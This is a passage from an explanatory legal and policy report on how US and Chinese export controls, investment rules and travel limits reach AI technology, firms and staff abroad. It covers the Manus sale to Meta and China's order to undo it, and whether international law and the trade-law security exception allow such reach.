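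BIS did not control published weights, and it did not require a license for unpublished weights less powerful than the best published ones. Each release of a better open model would therefore have reduced what the United States controlled. This avoided stopping American companies from exporting what foreigners could already download, but it also meant that a foreign developer could narrow the US controls by publishing its own weights.

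Exporting controlled weights would have required a license for every destination. An exception would have covered companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, if they stored the weights securely in one of those countries. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial for companies based elsewhere.

The rule also applied to some weights that foreigners trained abroad. BIS treated a data center as a factory and its chips as essential equipment, so a model trained on controlled chips could count as the chips' "direct product". A French lab that trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips could have needed a US license to send the weights to Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model.

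Now that BIS has removed the entry, an American lab no longer needs a license to export model weights just because training them took more than 10²⁶ operations. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR as software or technology, so sending them to a company on the Entity List or to a Chinese military-intelligence agency can be illegal.

### An engineer takes a job in China

Suppose an American engineer leaves a lab in San Francisco to train language models for a lab in Hangzhou. As of December 2026, nothing in section 744.6 makes this job illegal in itself. If the lab is not on the Entity List and its work is civilian, she can probably take the job without a license. She could also accept shares as part of her pay, because the outbound investment rules exempt equity compensation.

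An American who takes a job at an AI firm abroad would need a license if she knew that her work might assist Chinese military intelligence. She might also need one to bring controlled chip designs with her. Taking her old employer's unpublished methods could break trade-secret law even if no export control applied.

A US citizen with a lawful job at an AI lab in China could still break the law by starting a training run. If she knows that someone smuggled the lab's Nvidia chips into China, General Prohibition Ten forbids her to use them. The same theory applies to Huawei's Ascend processors, which BIS considers likely to have been produced in violation of US export controls.

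The hardest case is a lab that sells one general model to thousands of customers, including a military-intelligence agency. An engineer's work on the model may "benefit" the agency in the ordinary sense of the word. BIS has not explained whether knowing about that customer is enough to make all her work on the model illegal. A cautious engineer would ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the answer would tell her only how BIS reads the rule.

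### The same engineer goes to London

If the engineer joins a British lab instead, she remains a US person, and the limits on weapons and military intelligence still apply, but an ordinary job at a civilian lab involves neither. Even if she trains a more powerful model than any in the United States, the EAR give BIS no general power to stop her. China, by contrast, restricts the travel of some of its AI staff.

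If the lab designs its own chips, an American employee also benefits from the exclusion for employees of companies in partner countries. She would lose the exclusion if a Chinese company bought most of the lab, but the exclusion matters only if she authorizes, delivers or services equipment for chipmakers in D:5 countries or Macau.

When an American AI researcher leaves San Francisco for a job in Britain, the technology she brings may still be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but most of it can go there without a license. If her new employer later sends it to China, that is a reexport and may need a license. Export controls therefore do little to keep American AI researchers from working for competitors in allied countries.

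### An American lab trains a model in its own data center abroad

Suppose an American lab owns data centers in Norway, Malaysia and the UAE. It normally needs no license to receive AI chips in Norway. In Malaysia, the exemption for US-headquartered companies applies if the supplier files its reports. The lab still needs a license in the UAE, and BIS can attach conditions on who may use the chips and how the lab protects them.

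Once the lab lawfully has the chips, it can train its own civilian model in any of the three countries. It needs no license simply to copy its weights there, because 4E091 is gone. The caps on American companies' overseas computing power are also gone, along with the AI Diffusion Rule. It makes little difference whether the data center belongs to a branch or a subsidiary, because section 744.6 does not restrict civilian training for an American company.

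The answer changes if the lab rents the data center's computing power to Chinese companies, shares its model weights with a partner on the Entity List, or wants to train models in China, where both the chip controls and the outbound investment rules apply.

The government's options are less clear if it decides that a civilian training run is itself dangerous. BIS could refuse licenses for more chips in the UAE, or enforce any conditions it had attached to existing licenses. It could also write a new control on chips or weights, as it did in January 2025. But its power under section 744.6 to inform a company that it needs a license applies only to support for the listed weapons and military-intelligence uses. Those uses do not include training a civilian model that might escape its developer's control or put people out of work.

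### Constitutional limits

The Constitution allows Congress to regulate Americans abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld penalties against an American in Paris who had ignored orders to return and testify. The Court reasoned that he still owed duties to the United States as a citizen. A law that forbade Americans to work for certain foreign labs would therefore not be invalid simply because the work took place abroad.

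The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle when a rule restricts information. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to classify, because people can run them but can barely read them. The government has a strong precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. That case concerned groups the government had designated as terrorists, so it may give less support to a ban on releasing weights to the public.

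A company that objects to an export control has few other ways to challenge it in court, because the 2018 act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims.

### Practical limits and giving up citizenship

Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, but American police cannot arrest an engineer in Hangzhou, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. The threat of prison works best on people who have family or savings in America or hope to return. It also works through employers, since a company that sells to the United States has reason to remove an American from a risky project before BIS asks about it.

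People can also stop being US persons, since green-card holders can give up permanent residence and citizens have a legal right to renounce their citizenship. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gerald Yin, the 82-year-old founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, renounced his US citizenship and restored his Chinese nationality. He planned to sell some of his shares to pay the resulting taxes. He may have had reasons other than the 2022 rule. Section 744.6 no longer applies to his work as long as he stays outside the United States, but the EAR still apply to any American machines and technology that AMEC uses.

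## How does China control AI technology, firms and staff that leave the country?

China has less power as a supplier over foreign AI companies than the United States does, because those companies need American technology much more than Chinese technology. China relies mainly on its power as a home state. Its AI controls apply to code written in China, companies founded there, and the founders themselves. Moving a company's headquarters to Singapore may take it outside the American headquarters test, but China can still object to how the company's technology and people left the country.

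### Which laws apply when AI technology leaves China

China has no single set of rules like the EAR. Several laws can apply to the same departure:

| Tool | What triggers it | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law | Export of listed dual-use, military or nuclear items, or of other items for a prohibited use | Refuse a license |
| Technology export catalogue | Transfer of a listed technology abroad | Forbid the transfer or require a license |
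| Foreign investment security review | A foreign investment that may affect national security | Impose conditions, prohibit the deal or order the parties to undo it |
| Data laws | Sending personal or "important" data abroad | Require a security assessment, a standard contract or certification |
| Outbound investment regulations | Investment abroad by a company or resident in China, and some later sales | Review the deal, order a sale or impose a fine |
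| Exit restrictions | Among other grounds, a breach of export rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | Stop a Chinese citizen from leaving |

China's Export Control Law, the closest equivalent to the American rules, includes a catch-all like those in the EAR. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, notes that an exporter may need a license for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the buyer plans a prohibited use.

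For AI software, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export usually matters more. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a license. One restricted entry covers "data-driven personalized information push services", meaning software that learns what each user likes and chooses content to match.

China added that entry in August 2020, the same month that President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance then needed a Chinese license to hand over the algorithm that picks videos for each user, which accounted for much of the app's value. Beijing could therefore keep the algorithm out of a sale, though the entry did not forbid the sale itself. China kept the entry when it updated the catalogue in July 2025.

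These rules can apply to companies that have already left China, according to Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. In a commentary translated in Geopolitechs' *Meta–Manus Deal May Have Violated China's Technology Export Controls*, Cui argues that regulators care more about which technology people or companies in China transferred abroad, when and how, than about a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one. If the transfer needed a license and nobody obtained one, the Chinese companies and the managers responsible can face administrative or criminal penalties, even if no goods crossed the border.

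China's data laws apply separately from its export controls, so a lab can have permission to export its technology and still break the law by sending user data with it. Ordinary use of a foreign AI model can raise the same problem. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) relayed press reports that China's internet regulator was investigating in September 2026 whether the AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Claude, an American model.

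### How Manus left China

The best-known use of these powers concerns Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and carries out other tasks. Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in 2022. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, and Chinese state media praised Manus as the country's next DeepSeek.

The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company that April. The US Treasury then began examining whether this broke its outbound investment rules. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*, American lawyers argued that it did not, because the parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and stored Manus's data outside China.

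In the summer of 2025, the company moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Chinese founders often make this move to raise foreign money, and critics call it "Singapore-washing". The move seems to have worked in Washington. Many officials there stopped paying attention to the company once it had moved, according to press reports that Cui quotes.

Meta acquired Manus on December 29, 2025. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and the higher figure included $500 million to keep employees from leaving. A Meta spokesman said that Manus would no longer have Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China.

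Cui doubted that this was enough. Chinese company records showed that Manus's core team still owned two companies in Beijing, directly or indirectly. The team had done its early research in China, and nobody had confirmed that its members had given up Chinese nationality. Cui did not establish that any of Manus's technology was in the catalogue. The entry that affected TikTok covers recommendation systems and may not cover an agent that carries out tasks.

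### The order to undo the sale

China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation just over a week after Meta announced its purchase of Manus. Officials said publicly that they were examining technology export controls and rules on sending data abroad, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Officials had also considered using competition law, according to press reports. Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's founders from leaving the country during the investigation.

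On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Its published decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

The NDRC also did not explain in its decision which law Manus or Meta had broken. Lawyers infer that it relied on the Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments, in force since 2021, because the decision came from the NDRC office that runs those reviews. O'Melveny adds that the other laws would have worked less well. Export and data rules let officials punish a transfer, but not reverse a change of ownership. A competition case would have taken longer and required the regulator to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning.

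China's security review measures cover investments within China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The consultancy Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* suggests two arguments Beijing could make for applying them. One is that the original business still had a presence in China. The other is that the technology should never have left, so China never lost its authority over it. The first argument would apply only to companies that kept a presence in China, while the second could apply to almost any startup that did its early research there.

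The NDRC has not publicly chosen between them. Its order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which O'Melveny reads as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure. O'Melveny also describes the order as the first under these measures to undo a deal that had already closed.

### Why Meta complied, and what happened to Manus

Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. Meta did not challenge the order, although it has no operations in China for the authorities to close. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada points out that Meta earns a significant share of its advertising revenue from companies in China, which Beijing could have told to advertise elsewhere. If the founders were unable to leave China, Meta also had reason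 to settle quickly. Meta has not confirmed either explanation.

In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) cited a press report that early investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

Manus announced on August 11 that it was becoming independent again. It told some users to save their work by August 23, because it would delete everything they had generated since Meta bought the company. According to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Manus attributed this to rules "in specific parts of the world" but did not say which ones.

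Manus's original founders were running it independently again by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). This does not establish that the investors completed the buyback or that Manus became a Chinese company. It is also hard to know how fully the parties reversed the sale, because Meta's engineers had worked with the technology for months and would keep what they had learned even if Meta returned the shares and Manus deleted files.

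### What the 2026 outbound investment regulations cover

Ten days before the Manus order, China's cabinet, the State Council, approved new regulations on investment abroad. Premier Li Qiang signed them on May 5 as State Council Order No. 837, and they took effect on July 1, 2026. In a question-and-answer session published by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), officials said China had long relied on rules from individual ministries, which no longer met its needs as geopolitical risks grew.

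Xinhua's English text, *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, defines investors as companies, other organizations and individual residents within China. The Hong Kong law firm Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) notes that this includes foreign-owned companies established in China, such as the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker. Providing money, other assets, shares, loans or guarantees counts as an investment if it gives the investor ownership, control or similar rights abroad.

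The regulations therefore cover more than cash. Suppose a founder in Hangzhou sets up a company in the Cayman Islands with a subsidiary in Singapore, and gives it her startup's code in exchange for shares:

1. Giving the code to the Cayman company counts as an investment abroad, even if no money leaves China.
2. If the catalogue restricts the technology, she needs permission to export it.
3. She cannot avoid this by sending engineers instead of files. Article 13 forbids unlicensed transfers of restricted technology by posting staff abroad, organizing people to work there, giving technical guidance or arranging training.
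4. If she later sells the Singapore business to an American company, Article 15 allows a security review of the sale.

*PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, reaches the same conclusion about such structures. A company incorporated abroad is not an investor within China, so the regulations mostly bind it through the people and companies in China that set it up, own it or supply it. Freshfields adds that the penalties do not apply directly to a foreign buyer, but the buyer could lose what it bought.

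The definition depends on residence, unlike the US-person rules, which apply to American citizens wherever they live. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for years and starts a company there with local money is probably not an "individual resident" of China. The regulations have no provision that applies their penalties to investments completed before July 1, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada warns that officials could apply them retroactively. A later sale of such an investment can still trigger a review.

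### Fines of 1% and forced sales

The authorities can order an investor who makes a prohibited investment to stop, sell the shares or assets by a deadline, and give up any illegal gains. If the investor disobeys, the authorities add a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested. They can fine the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The first fine for failing to register an investment or get approval is 0.1% to 0.5%.

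The regulations set the maximum fine at 10 per mille, or 1%, though some English-language accounts give it as 10%. On a $2.5 billion deal, the maximum would be $25 million. A company the size of Meta could treat that as a business expense, but a forced sale would be much harder to absorb. A Chinese investor could also be banned from investing abroad for one to three years.

Anyone who defies a security review can be fined under the regulations, which set no maximum. Violators can also be prosecuted if their conduct is a crime under other laws.

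Companies still cannot tell which deals need a review. Article 15 covers investments that "affect or may affect national security". As of June, according to Freshfields, the government had not yet published thresholds, procedures or deadlines. Freshfields expects officials to examine AI and semiconductors, among other sectors.

### Training a Chinese model in a foreign data center

None of the 34 articles in Order No. 837 specifies where a Chinese company may train its models or which chips it may use abroad. Officials could introduce such limits without new legislation, because Article 11 lets them decide which investments abroad to encourage, restrict or prohibit. They could, for example, restrict Chinese companies from building data centers in countries that accept American inspections.

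Existing rules affect how a Chinese company trains AI models abroad. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Client Alert*, advise AI companies to check whether their models, algorithms and source code are on a control list, and whether staff abroad can log in to systems or read model parameters stored in China. They add that running a model on foreign computers may count as sending data abroad or exporting a technical service.

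Suppose a lab in Hangzhou rents 700 Nvidia H100s in Malaysia. The cluster is below the threshold in the American remote access rule, which concerns the chips and who uses them, but the lab also has to check Chinese rules on what it sends to Malaysia. Uploading a partly trained model could require a technology license if the catalogue covers it, and uploading customer conversations could require a data security assessment. If the lab sends engineers to run the cluster, it also has to consider whether the rules cover what they know.

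The lab could reduce these problems by training on public data with published methods and keeping its most valuable code in China. This is harder for a company that trains its best model abroad, because the weights are produced in Malaysia before anyone copies them to Hangzhou.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

China has long restricted foreign travel by senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information. Bloomberg's sources say it has also restricted travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since the beginning of 2026.

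According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the authorities had widened these limits to well-known startup founders and the heads of other strategically important AI companies. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission from Beijing even for short trips abroad, and they expected the list of people affected to grow. The Chinese government has published no such list.

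State Council Order No. 841, in force since September 15, 2026, lets the Commerce Ministry and other national authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that someone's job or employer alone is not sufficient reason for an exit ban. The authorities must normally give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and how to appeal, except in national security cases and criminal investigations.

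These conditions may give an AI researcher only limited protection, because the national security exception could apply to the cases in which a researcher most needs an explanation. The order also sets no maximum length for a ban on this ground, although it limits bans for some other offenses to three years.

An older provision of China's exit and entry law is a more likely basis for the reported limits on AI staff than Order No. 841. The limits began months before the order took effect, and they cover people whom nobody has accused of breaking a rule, along with their families. The older provision lets national authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests. Some of the limits may also be informal. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's own approval system from a formal ban that border officers enforce, so an employee who ignores the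 employer's system might lose their job but still be allowed to leave the country.

Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official responsible for China policy, said the new order "legalized" practices that previously had no legal basis (BNN Bloomberg, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*, 2026). The order directly concerns Taiwan because Beijing regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens. As of November 6, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that examined the order, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology provision.

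### Rare earths and the 0.1% threshold

China has power as a supplier of rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and many electronics. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it.

On October 9, 2025, China announced rules that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese license for certain exports from one foreign country to another. The rules covered listed products made abroad if Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of the product's value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making, even when the material came from elsewhere.

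The second test works like the American FDPR, and the first resembles the American de minimis rule but with a much lower limit. Suppose a Japanese factory sells a batch of magnets for $10,000. Under the first test, $10 of listed Chinese material would have been enough to require a license. The usual American limit of 25% would allow $2,500 of controlled content.

Under the rules, Chinese officials also planned to review exports case by case if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. A foreign chip-equipment maker could therefore have needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments for the same machine.

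China suspended these rules on November 7, 2025, after a trade agreement with the United States and before the provisions on foreign-made products took effect. CIRS's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials* lists six announcements suspended until November 10, 2026. The day before that deadline, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension of the American Affiliates Rule ends on the same date. Pillsbury noted when the suspension began that China could bring the rules back.

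China has suspended its most ambitious extraterritorial rules, but other controls remain in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters in China still need licenses for seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including two used in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. In January 2026, China also banned dual-use exports that would support Japan's military. Zhong Lun explains that this ban applies whichever country the goods pass through, so a Korean company that resells Chinese-made drone parts to the Japanese military could violate Chinese law.

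### Published thresholds and official discretion

American chip rules are long and change often, but a seller can usually work out whether they apply, for example by checking whether a chip reaches 4,800 TPP (total processing performance). China's review of outbound investment has no such threshold, and the NDRC did not explain its decision on Manus, so other founders have little basis for predicting how it would treat them.

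The United States has published many more of the limits that matter to an AI company than China has, but both countries use precise rules and official discretion. China's technology catalogue describes what it restricts in technical terms, and the 0.1% threshold was as precise as anything in the EAR. American officials use discretion when they review licenses case by case or negotiate chip sales with Gulf governments.

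A company can avoid a control that has a published threshold by designing a chip or renting a cluster just below it. Under a vague rule, cautious companies ask for permission even when they may not need it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argues that this caution gives Beijing control without requiring it to act. But a government that never explains its limits will also deter some deals it would have approved.

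The United States and China also depend on different kinds of leverage. A Norwegian data center operator that wants more Nvidia chips has reason to comply with US rules but little reason to comply with Chinese ones. China can put much more pressure on a Chinese founder in Singapore whose parents, former employees or remaining business are in China, and it can detain him at the airport when he visits.

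China's leverage over founders who leave tends to weaken with time, because they have less to lose as they move their families, sell their Chinese companies and hire new teams abroad. American leverage would weaken mainly if Chinese or other suppliers offered comparable chips.

Each country may adopt more of the other's methods. Cui expects China to consider controls on reexports and deemed exports, and notes that Chinese legislators are watching how Washington restricts US persons. Freshfields already sees a similarity between Article 13 and the deemed-export rule, but it is a loose one, because Article 13 concerns technology that people take or send across the border.

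### The case for China's measures and their cost to startups

China can point out that the United States acted first in the Manus case. Benchmark's investment drew the attention of the US Treasury, and Manus then cut its ties to China. Cui was surprised by how strongly US investment rules had affected the company. From Beijing's point of view, Washington had helped push a leading Chinese AI company abroad, and an American competitor had then bought it.

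Chinese officials also had reason to worry that other companies would follow. Trivium China asks what would have stopped more important startups, such as DeepSeek, from leaving if Beijing had accepted the sale. If moving to Singapore for six months were enough to escape technology controls, few founders with an American buyer would stay in China. The United States restricts its own people and money for similar reasons, although it does not require AI researchers at private companies to get permission for personal travel abroad.

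These arguments support having some control more than they support the control China used. Beijing could have published which AI technologies need a license and warned Manus of a problem in the summer of 2025. Instead, it acted after the company had moved, the buyer had paid and the two businesses had started to combine. Its one-sentence order gives founders who want to obey the law very little guidance.

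Startups bear much of the burden of these controls. Foreign venture capital firms often invest in the hope of selling to a large company, and the largest buyers of AI startups are American. An investor who thinks Beijing may reverse such a sale will pay less for the shares or insist that the startup be based outside China from the start. Export controls do not fix weak domestic demand or poor financing for new technology, which Cui identifies as the underlying problem because they encourage good teams to leave China altogether when they go global.

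It is too early to measure how many founders have changed their plans, but Bloomberg and Trivium both expect the measures to encourage some to leave earlier. The law gives them a reason to do so. If a Chinese graduate develops her technology in Singapore from the start, with foreign money and no company in China, she has exported no Chinese technology and made no outbound investment for Beijing to review.

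## Does international law allow this reach?

No general treaty sets out how far a state's laws may extend. The limits come mainly from custom, meaning practices that states follow and accept as law. Custom requires a genuine connection between a state and whatever it regulates abroad, and lawyers group the acceptable connections into a few principles. Most US and Chinese controls on AI satisfy at least one. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is the hardest control to justify when it stops foreigners from trading foreign-made goods.

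### The accepted grounds

Voetelink describes the main grounds on which a state can make rules about conduct abroad:

- **Territory:** A state can regulate what happens within its borders, including conduct that begins abroad and ends there.
- **Effects:** A state can regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if it has a "direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable" economic effect at home. US courts developed this ground in antitrust cases. It remains controversial, although an EU court has used a similar test for mergers.
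- **Nationality:** A state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.
- **Protection:** A state can regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens its security or another vital interest. The standard examples are espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and plotting to evade its immigration laws.

A further ground, universal jurisdiction, covers crimes such as piracy and genocide and has little to do with chips.

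The protective principle exists because the state where the conduct takes place may have no reason to stop it. For example, a country may have no law against forging another country's passports if the forgery does it no harm.

### Which country a company belongs to

The nationality principle is harder to apply to companies than to people. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1970). The company was incorporated in Canada and did business in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The ICJ rejected the claim because any wrong was done to the company itself, which was Canadian.

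The Court applied the traditional rule that a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. It noted that some states also look at where a company's managers or owners are, but found that no such test was generally accepted. The company had done business outside Canada from the start, but this had not weakened its Canadian nationality. By the same reasoning, an AI lab incorporated in Canada would still be Canadian even if all its data centers were in Norway.

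The judgment concerned only which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. Voetelink also uses it to decide which state may regulate a company. He adds that international law does not generally accept the American practice of regulating foreign companies because Americans own or control them. The US-person rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) avoid this problem by leaving out foreign subsidiaries, but the US sanctions on Cuba and Iran cover them.

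The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over the chip, and uses the location of the buyer's parent company to decide which sales are risky. Under this headquarters test, BIS treats the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company much like its parent. That may seem to conflict with *Barcelona Traction*, but BIS does not claim that the subsidiary is American.

BIS could also find some support in the judgment. The Court accepted that the law may look behind a company's separate identity to stop it from evading legal requirements, and recalled that wartime laws on enemy property had done this even to the enacting state's own companies. But the Court treated such cases as exceptional, and the wartime laws were instruments of economic warfare, whereas the United States and China are not at war.

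### Matching the grounds to the rules

| Rule | Whom it restricts | Strongest ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-person controls | Americans anywhere and people in the United States | Nationality and territory | Green-card holders abroad are residents, not nationals |
| China's licenses for technology leaving China | People and companies in China | Territory | Does not explain control over later sales abroad |
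| China's order to undo the Manus sale | An American buyer and a company in Singapore | Protection | China published no reasons |
| FDPR for AI chips, including the headquarters test | Foreign sellers and data center operators | Protection | Developing AI is unlike espionage or counterfeiting |
| FDPR for Huawei and similar companies | Foreign sellers of almost any product | Protection | Covers harmless goods |

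Controls on a state's own nationals are the easiest to defend because they interfere little with other states' authority. If the United States forbids an American engineer in London to help a Chinese military-intelligence agency, Britain can still decide what British engineers may do. A US ban on a Taiwanese factory selling a Taiwanese-made chip to a Malaysian company is harder to defend. It can block a sale that both Taiwan and Malaysia allow, and the only American connection may be the software or machines used to make the chip.

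That connection does not satisfy the territorial principle if the chip never enters the United States. It does not satisfy the nationality principle either, because a chip cannot have a nationality. Teter argues that the effects doctrine also does not apply, because the chain of events between most sales under the FDPR and any harm in the United States is too long and speculative. This leaves only the protective principle as a possible basis for jurisdiction.

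The original 1959 rule had one more argument in its favor, because recipients of the technology had promised in writing to limit resale and so had arguably accepted some American control. The newer versions can cover a factory that made no such promise.

China's legal position depends on whether it acts before or after the code leaves the country. Requiring a founder in Hangzhou to get a license before sending code to Singapore is an ordinary use of territorial power. Once the code is in Singapore, China's claim over it based on origin is no stronger than the United States' claim over an American-origin chip abroad. China could defend the Manus order on grounds of territory, nationality or protection, but because it gave no reasons, other states cannot judge whether the order was justified.

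### Can national security justify the FDPR?

Voetelink concludes that the FDPR is permissible in principle. The original version is the easiest case, because a sensitive product that a rival could use against the United States is still dangerous when it is made abroad with sensitive American technology. Voetelink also accepts the Huawei version, because the US government feared that Huawei's equipment would give the Chinese government secret access to American telecommunications networks, which would be a modern form of espionage.

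AI chips are harder to fit under the protective principle. Voetelink says it is "a big step" from the threats the principle traditionally covers to China's development of AI, but thinks the United States has a plausible case. Under its policy of Military-Civil Fusion, China wants civilian technology to serve its armed forces, so better commercial AI could also mean better weapons.

Voetelink mainly criticizes BIS for giving reasons that are too general. It cites national security whenever it expands the FDPR, but doesn't always show how a particular change protects the country. This matters because the protective principle has no fixed list of vital interests, so a state could abuse it by calling almost anything a security threat. Foreign policy goals alone don't satisfy the principle, as European governments pointed out in the 1982 dispute over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

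Teter argues that the Entity List versions of the rule probably violate international law already, or soon will, first because of the ordinary goods they can cover. The Huawei version could cover a French robot vacuum cleaner or a ten-year-old desktop computer in a junkyard. Teter argues that BIS would restrict such products directly if it thought they were dangerous, but companies sell them freely almost everywhere. Seagate's hard drives were similarly ordinary.

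The second argument is that the United States traded its controls for economic concessions. It suspended the Affiliates Rule, with its 50% ownership test, when China agreed to pause its rare-earth controls. Teter infers that Washington saw the rule as something to bargain with rather than a security need. The rule is also poorly suited to its stated purpose of preventing diversion. It would cover a company in which 50 listed firms each own 1%, even though none of them controls it, but not a company in which one listed firm owns 49% and thousands of small shareholders own the rest.

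The bargaining argument is weaker than it appears. Rare earths go into missiles as well as cars, so China's concession had some security value. Governments also trade away weapons in arms-control treaties without admitting that they never needed them. The United States suspended only the extension to affiliates and left the Huawei version in force.

The same argument may be stronger against the AI chip controls, which Teter criticizes less, because the UAE promised to invest in the United States as part of its agreement on American chips.

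### The threat or the goods?

Voetelink and Teter reach different conclusions, but both rely on the protective principle and would accept a narrow FDPR aimed at a real threat. They disagree partly because Voetelink wrote in 2023, before BIS issued and then suspended the Affiliates Rule.

But Voetelink and Teter also rank the versions differently. Voetelink finds the Huawei version fairly easy to justify and the 2022 rules on chips for China among the hardest. Teter objects most to the Entity List versions and thinks international law would probably defer to rules that identify specific dangerous products, even if they apply to many buyers. Voetelink compares the threat with those the protective principle traditionally covers, while Teter asks whether the goods themselves are dangerous.

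Teter's approach works less well for a rule aimed at a dangerous buyer, because cutting off a company's ordinary supplies can weaken it even if each item is harmless. Teter accepts this for a missile manufacturer in Beijing, but not for hundreds of companies whose business is mostly commercial. The disagreement about the Entity List therefore depends largely on how dangerous each listed company is, which cannot be determined from the rule's text.

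The advanced computing version, which covers AI chips, avoids Teter's main objection because it applies only to certain products and so doesn't affect a buyer of vacuum cleaners. BIS singles out chips by their performance and has explained how they could help China's military.

Its weakness is that it now applies worldwide, even to sales for which BIS requires no license. The remote access rule intrudes more, because it can stop a Norwegian data center from renting chips to a Chinese company for purely civilian work. Its exception for commercial recommender systems helps BIS argue that the agency considered which uses are dangerous. The license exemption for American-owned data centers in countries such as Malaysia weakens that argument, because its purpose looks partly commercial.

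### The security exception in trade law

A control that satisfies the principles of jurisdiction can still violate a trade treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, prohibits most trade restrictions. Its Article XXI exempts action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, arms or other military supplies, or take place during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

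Renting out computing power is a service, so a complaint about the remote access rule could also involve the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Its security exception, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), is almost the same as the one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and refers to services that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly".

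No World Trade Organization (WTO) panel interpreted these exceptions until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way through Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security needs. The panel disagreed, and set out a test that IELP Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) quotes at length:

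1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or emergency. An emergency can include armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state.
2. The state chooses its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. It cannot relabel ordinary trade interests as security.
3. The state must explain those interests, in more detail if the emergency is further removed from armed conflict.
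4. The measure must be at least plausible as a way of protecting them.

Russia met all four conditions, so the test is not very demanding. According to the blog, the United States could also show an emergency but would struggle to connect it to the steel tariffs then in dispute. BIS could make that connection more easily for AI chips, which have clear military uses. But because the US rivalry with China is not an armed conflict, the United States would need to give more detailed reasons than a country at war. Voetelink asks for much the same justification under the law of jurisdiction.

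Teter applies the panel's good-faith test to both trade law and jurisdiction. The test is not binding in either area, because the panel was interpreting a trade treaty in one dispute, but it is a reasonable way to separate real security measures from pretexts.

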